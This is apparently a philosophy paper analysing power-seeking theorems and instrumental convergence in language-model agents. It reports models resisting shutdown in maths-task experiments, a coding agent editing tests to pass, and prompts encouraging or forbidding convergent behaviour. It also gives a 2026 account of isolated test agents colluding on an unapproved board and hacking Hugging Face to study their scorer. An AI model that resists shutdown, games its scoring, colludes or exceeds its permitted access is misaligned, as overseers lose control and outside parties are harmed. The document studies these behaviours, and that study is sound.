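Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five objections to such theorems. One is the worry behind Dreamland, that designers might easily fix the threat. The others are that the theorems prove the wrong conclusion, portray AI as both wise and foolish, leave out what designers do, and leave out morality. In his 2026 paper, he adds that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by redistributing its rewards.

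He is right that the theorems don't prove *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*. Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that these policies will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Power in their sense is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Tarsney gives an example in which power involves no conflict. If every member of a group ordering pizza would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. The catastrophic claim therefore needs the further premise that the agent and humanity want incompatible things.

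Thorstad calls another difficulty the wise fool problem. The agents in these arguments are clever enough to overpower humanity, but their models come from simple reinforcement learning, which captures only a small part of human thought. The models also leave out moral understanding and motivation, although current systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. A defender can reply that a utility function describes what an agent prefers, however complex the thinking behind it. Tarsney's framework doesn't use reinforcement learning, and some of the utility functions it covers would rank human disempowerment last. Such functions may be rare in a random draw, so the important question is whether a random draw is a good guide to the goals AI systems will have.

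Thorstad doubts that counting permutations of an agent's values shows how likely it is to behave a certain way, because people want to know what will happen given the choices that designers make. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding values for blackmail and murder creates many more permutations that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that prefers shutdown to harming people need not have that preference by luck, since its training may have made it likely.

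This objection refutes the view that permutations describe how agents form their goals. They are better understood as describing an observer's ignorance. An observer with no evidence about a machine's goal could reasonably start by assigning the permutations equal probability. But designers do have evidence, from the machine's training, its behaviour and perhaps its internals, and they should adjust the probabilities accordingly. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of future AI will be anything like random, though he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be cause for alarm.

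Thorstad argues that misalignment supports the catastrophic claim only if the agent cares far too little about disempowering people, or values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. A milder misalignment, such as putting slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, wouldn't be enough. He doubts that training will produce the more severe kind. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer in a conversation is better evidence of moral understanding than of what an agent would do when it had something to gain.

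### What capability adds

Turner and colleagues' theorems already assume a great deal of capability, because an optimal agent knows what its actions will do and carries them out perfectly. The basic case shows how much this matters. Suppose the robot that stays on achieves the outcome it is aiming for with probability *q*, and otherwise ends up with one of the three at random. With utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it chooses to stay on with probability

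1/2 + *q*/4

A robot with no control over the result stays on 50% of the time. This rises to 62.5% with partial control (*q* = 0.5), and only a robot with full control reaches 75%. Staying on is useful to an agent only to the extent that it can use the time to affect the result.

The system also has to find the means, which a chess program with no model of the room can't do. And a robot that can identify the wall lever that cuts its power may be unable to reach it. The definitions of capability have to cover both kinds of failure, and a high average score across many tasks could hide either.

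Gallow warns against assuming that a superintelligence could gain power at little cost. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so he treats claims about low costs as claims about the agent's desires. How much an agent minds losing an hour does depend on its desires, but how many hours a plan takes and how likely it is to fail depend on skill. The skilful sand-counter had a reason to seize a thousand machines and the clumsy one didn't, although both had the same goal. But skill doesn't make every means worthwhile. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would delay the delivery, so even a brilliant agent should set off at once.

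### What each account could support

A definition of capability can support only *Goal Realization*, the claim about what would help a system achieve its goals, because it does not specify what the system will try to do. Accounts of agency and rationality can support stronger claims. The table gives the strongest claim each account could support and the further premise it would need. Claims about what agents will do also require the agents to be capable enough to find and use the means to their goals.

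| Account | Strongest claim | Further premise |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency** | | |
| A goal that predicts behaviour (Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues) | Goal Pursuit | The same goal predicts what the system does when it could gain resources or prevent a shutdown |
| Beliefs and desires that cause actions | Goal Pursuit | The desires are about outcomes far enough ahead for resources to help |
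| Six abilities, including planning and flexibility | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Vast power serves the system's goals, and nothing in them outweighs the harm to people |
| Adapting when the effects of actions change | Goal Pursuit | The system adapts for distant outcomes too, and keeps the same goal while it does |
| A goal that comes from training or selection (Butlin) | Goal Realization | Resources would help with the goal that the system's history gives it |
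| **Rationality** | | |
| Consistent preferences | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | The preferences are about outcomes, and the agent prefers a risky attempt at vast power to what it can expect otherwise |
| Taking the means to one's goals | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Seeking vast power promotes the agent's goals better than every alternative (Sharadin); for goal preservation, the agent also judges the future by its present goal |
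| The best program for a given machine | Goal Pursuit | Seeking resources or avoiding shutdown pays off in the situations where the program usually runs |
| Responding to good reasons | Goal Pursuit | There is good reason for many kinds of agent to acquire some resources |
| **Capability** | | |
| Average success across many goals (Legg and Hutter) | Goal Realization | The skill carries over to the system's own goal and to the real world |
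| Achieving outcomes high in one's own ranking (Yudkowsky) | Goal Realization | The skill extends to acquiring and using resources |
| Success when the system tries (Harding and Sharadin) | Goal Realization | The abilities tested include acquiring resources and using them for many different goals |

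## Applying the definitions to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a neural network that predicts text, joined to a program that runs some of that text as commands and returns the results to the network. The network also receives its instructions, files and earlier steps as text. An observer has to decide which part of this system is the agent before asking what its goal is, because different parts can have different goals.

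### The network, the character and the system

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) distinguishes the network from a character it simulates. In the first phase of training, the network learns to predict all kinds of text, which requires it to model the people and fictional characters in that text. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whose replies the network generates for users. The deployed system is distinct from both and includes the network and the software around it. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals to the Assistant, as readers do to a character in a story, but they are more cautious about the network.

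This account explains why networks trained to write insecure code have gone on to produce statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when networks were trained on the same code with prompts that explicitly asked for it to be insecure, because only unrequested flaws suggest a malicious author. By the same reasoning, a coding agent rewarded for editing tests might learn to play a character who cheats.

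A character's goals can also come from fiction. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, including a mention of a secret goal. Claude continued the text by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training encouraged this goal, and think it probably came from stories about AI. If so, Claude's answer is poor evidence of what the system would do with control of a real factory.

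Whether the network also has goals of its own is an open question. It might play the Assistant for hidden reasons, or it might be like an operating system that simulates a person and has no goals beyond the simulation.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers for what a user is talking to: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of it, and a single thread of conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, which he calls "quasi-agents". Two users of the same network would then be talking to two agents.

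Another option is to apply the definitions to the whole system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents as a language model inside a larger program, with files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its goals, and the program feeds important memories to the model, which plans the next day. Rewriting the backstory would change the agent's goals without changing the model. But the written goals can guide the model only when they are part of its input. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent meant to protect privacy has that aim active only while the information it is processing includes something about privacy.

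| What counts as the agent | Where its goal comes from | What a new instruction does |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Training | Puts the same agent in a new situation |
| The character | Training, including the people and stories in the text | May bring out other traits or another character |
| The conversation | The text so far, as the network interprets it | Changes the goal of this agent only |
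| The whole system | The network, instructions and files together | Changes part of the agent |

### How the choice affects the definitions

Suppose half the users of a coding agent ask it to repair a function, the other half ask it to correct the test, and it always does what they ask. Across all these conversations, the goal of repairing the function predicts its choices no better than guessing, so the network scores 0 for that goal on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. In the conversations where the user wants a repair, the same goal predicts every choice and scores 1 bit. The goal of doing what the user asks scores 1 bit throughout. An observer might conclude that the network's goal is to follow requests, while the goal in a conversation where the user wants a repair is to repair the function. Following requests is a goal about what people want, but the observer attributes it only because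 it predicts what the network does.

Consistency also depends on whether the agent is taken to be the network or a single conversation. A network that prefers repairs in one conversation and edits in another has inconsistent preferences, even if each conversation is consistent. Mazeika and colleagues pooled many answers from each model, so their rankings describe networks better than single conversations. A trader could make money from the inconsistency only if the agent carried its losses from one conversation to the next.

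Which actions are means-end rational depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the conversation, it ends when the conversation ends. If it is the network, ending one conversation hardly matters, and the comparable threat is deletion or retraining. An observer who says that a system preserves itself therefore needs to specify what would have to survive. Capability usually belongs to the whole system, including the model and its harness, since GPT-6 Astra's score on the same games changed so much with the harness.

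### Three explanations for an edited test

The coding agent's user asked it to make the program pass the test, and it edited the test. Perhaps it took the request too literally. It might instead have learned a goal in training, such as getting a high score, that it would pursue even against a clear request. Or it might have no stable goal, and have edited the test because of some detail of the wording that would lead it to do something else on another day. *Position* (2025) gives some support to the last explanation, arguing that language-model agents face an "identity crisis" that comes from the models inside them, and that people shouldn't treat them as normal agents.

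Changing the situation can separate the three:

| Change | It takes requests too literally | It wants a high score | It has no stable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a working function and forbids editing the test | Repairs the function | Edits the test if that still scores better | May do either, depending on irrelevant wording |
| The user still asks for a pass, but the agent learns that only a hidden test affects its score | Edits the test | Repairs the function | May do either, depending on irrelevant wording |
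| Nobody sets a task or keeps a score, but a failing test is open to editing | Leaves the test alone | Leaves the test alone | May edit it if the surrounding text suggests it |

Removing the task would expose an agent that wants passing reports for their own sake, because it would still edit the open test. It wouldn't expose an agent that wants high scores, because without a score that agent gains nothing from the edit.

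A goal that comes from the user's request can lead to convergence too, so the first two explanations differ mainly in what people could do about it. A better request may be enough if the goal comes from the request, but it may only change how the agent pursues the goal if training produced it.

### Prompts that encourage or forbid convergence

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how far a short addition to the prompt can change a model's apparent tendency toward instrumental convergence. He used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviors such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying, escaping monitoring and deceiving people. One addition told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden, and forbade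 behaviors such as resisting shutdown.

The models were two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each came in three versions: a base model without later training, an "Instruct" version trained to follow instructions and a "Thinking" version trained for longer reasoning. Each model gave one response per prompt, and another language model, GPT-5.2, judged whether it proposed or endorsed a convergent strategy. The table gives the share of usable responses that did:

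| Model | With the encouraging addition | With the forbidding addition |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% |

The gap was almost 79 percentage points for the larger Instruct model, partly because it refused more scenarios on safety grounds with the forbidding addition (19.72%) than with the encouraging one (12.68%). Hoscilowicz notes that the larger Instruct and Thinking models converged less than the smaller ones when told not to. But the difference between 4.23% and 2.82% is only about one scenario, and he warns against reading much into differences of a few points.

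These results are evidence against the models having a strong goal of survival or power that prompts can't override, at least in written scenarios. They don't show that the models have no such tendency, because Hoscilowicz reports no results without an addition to the prompt. The high rates are weak evidence that the models worked out the value of staying on for themselves, since the encouraging addition asked them to preserve their ability to act. Hoscilowicz treats labels such as "shutdown avoidance" as descriptions of outputs, because several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings could explain the same outputs.

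A better test would omit both additions and vary whether staying on helps with the task. A model that follows requests literally should avoid shutdown only when staying on helps, while one that has survival as a goal in itself should sometimes avoid shutdown even when staying on doesn't help. If the model has no stable goal, rewording the scenario without changing its meaning may affect its behavior as much as changing the task. Hoscilowicz acknowledges that his rates may be sensitive to such rewording.

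### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

The 2025 shutdown experiments tested models' actions instead of their proposals. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

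A prompt telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if shutdown interfered with its current task reduced its rate to 67%, and saying that the shutdown request took priority over any other instruction reduced it to 2%.

Follow-up work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. The resistance disappeared when they also told three leading models how to comply, by continuing to call for the next problem. It was also absent when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This version matters if the agent is the network, because the threat extends beyond the current conversation.

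In the original experiment, the models were told to solve a set of problems and to let themselves be shut down, but they couldn't finish the problems if they allowed the shutdown. The follow-up also removed this conflict by asking for shutdown only after the models had finished, and they always complied. They could still have resisted, but they no longer had unfinished work. A model with a strong goal of staying on for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist as before.

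Thorstad argues that these experiments give little support to fears of catastrophe because they come from a single study of a single task, the task involved no significant harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He is right about catastrophe, but the results give more support to *Goal Pursuit*. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is using a means to its goal, as the chess robot does. Clearer instructions stopped this by giving shutdown priority over the task, but people can give such instructions only for conflicts they foresee.

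Grok 4's results are harder to classify. It usually resisted shutdown after fairly clear requests to allow it, which might suggest that training had made it put unusual weight on finishing the task. But an explicit order of priority nearly eliminated the resistance, so that weight wasn't fixed. Changing the reward would help show what Grok 4 was pursuing. If it were told that it would get full marks for shutting down and none for later answers, it should comply even without the order of priority if it was pursuing marks, but might carry on if it was following the instruction to solve the problems.

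### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which agents must attack prepared software through one specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all the agents were copies of an internal OpenAI model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

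METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked. Its investigators analysed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
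| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These figures are rough because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons, had no time to check the classifications in detail, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. An agent's stated reason may also differ from what caused its action.

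Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete through the specified weakness. They already had a way to cheat that would have earned full marks, but they believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and reject the cheating. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. On the belief-desire account, the agents kept looking for information about the scorer because they wanted a passing score and held this false belief.

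An overly literal reading of the instructions does not easily explain the agents' behaviour. The instructions told them to use only the specified weakness and said that other approaches would fail, and the agents discussed this rule at length. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part and a few limited what they did, but these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

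A goal of passing the benchmark fits better, though not perfectly. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the others. If each conversation is an agent, this looks like altruism or obedience to whichever agent gave the orders, although some volunteers reasoned that they were unlikely to pass anyway. If all the copies together are one agent, sacrificing a few can efficiently increase the total number of passes. METR also reports a researcher's remark that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of the behaviour without a shared goal.

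The incident is some evidence that real systems pursue convergent instrumental goals. Two thirds of the agents in the sample showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials, which have many uses. However, METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something interesting. Some may have acquired the goal by reading the board, in which case the goal would belong more to the conversation than to the network.

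Investigators could test these explanations in a sealed simulation. If they told the agents truthfully how the scorer worked, agents that wanted only a pass would lose their main reason to investigate it. They could also change the scorer to give full marks for correctly reporting that a task was impossible. Agents that wanted marks should then submit the report, while agents determined to complete the attack would keep trying. To test for a more general interest in resources, investigators could remove the benchmark but leave the message board and the same access. If the agents still collected credentials, investigators should repeat the test with an empty board, since old messages could give the agents a task that nobody had assigned.
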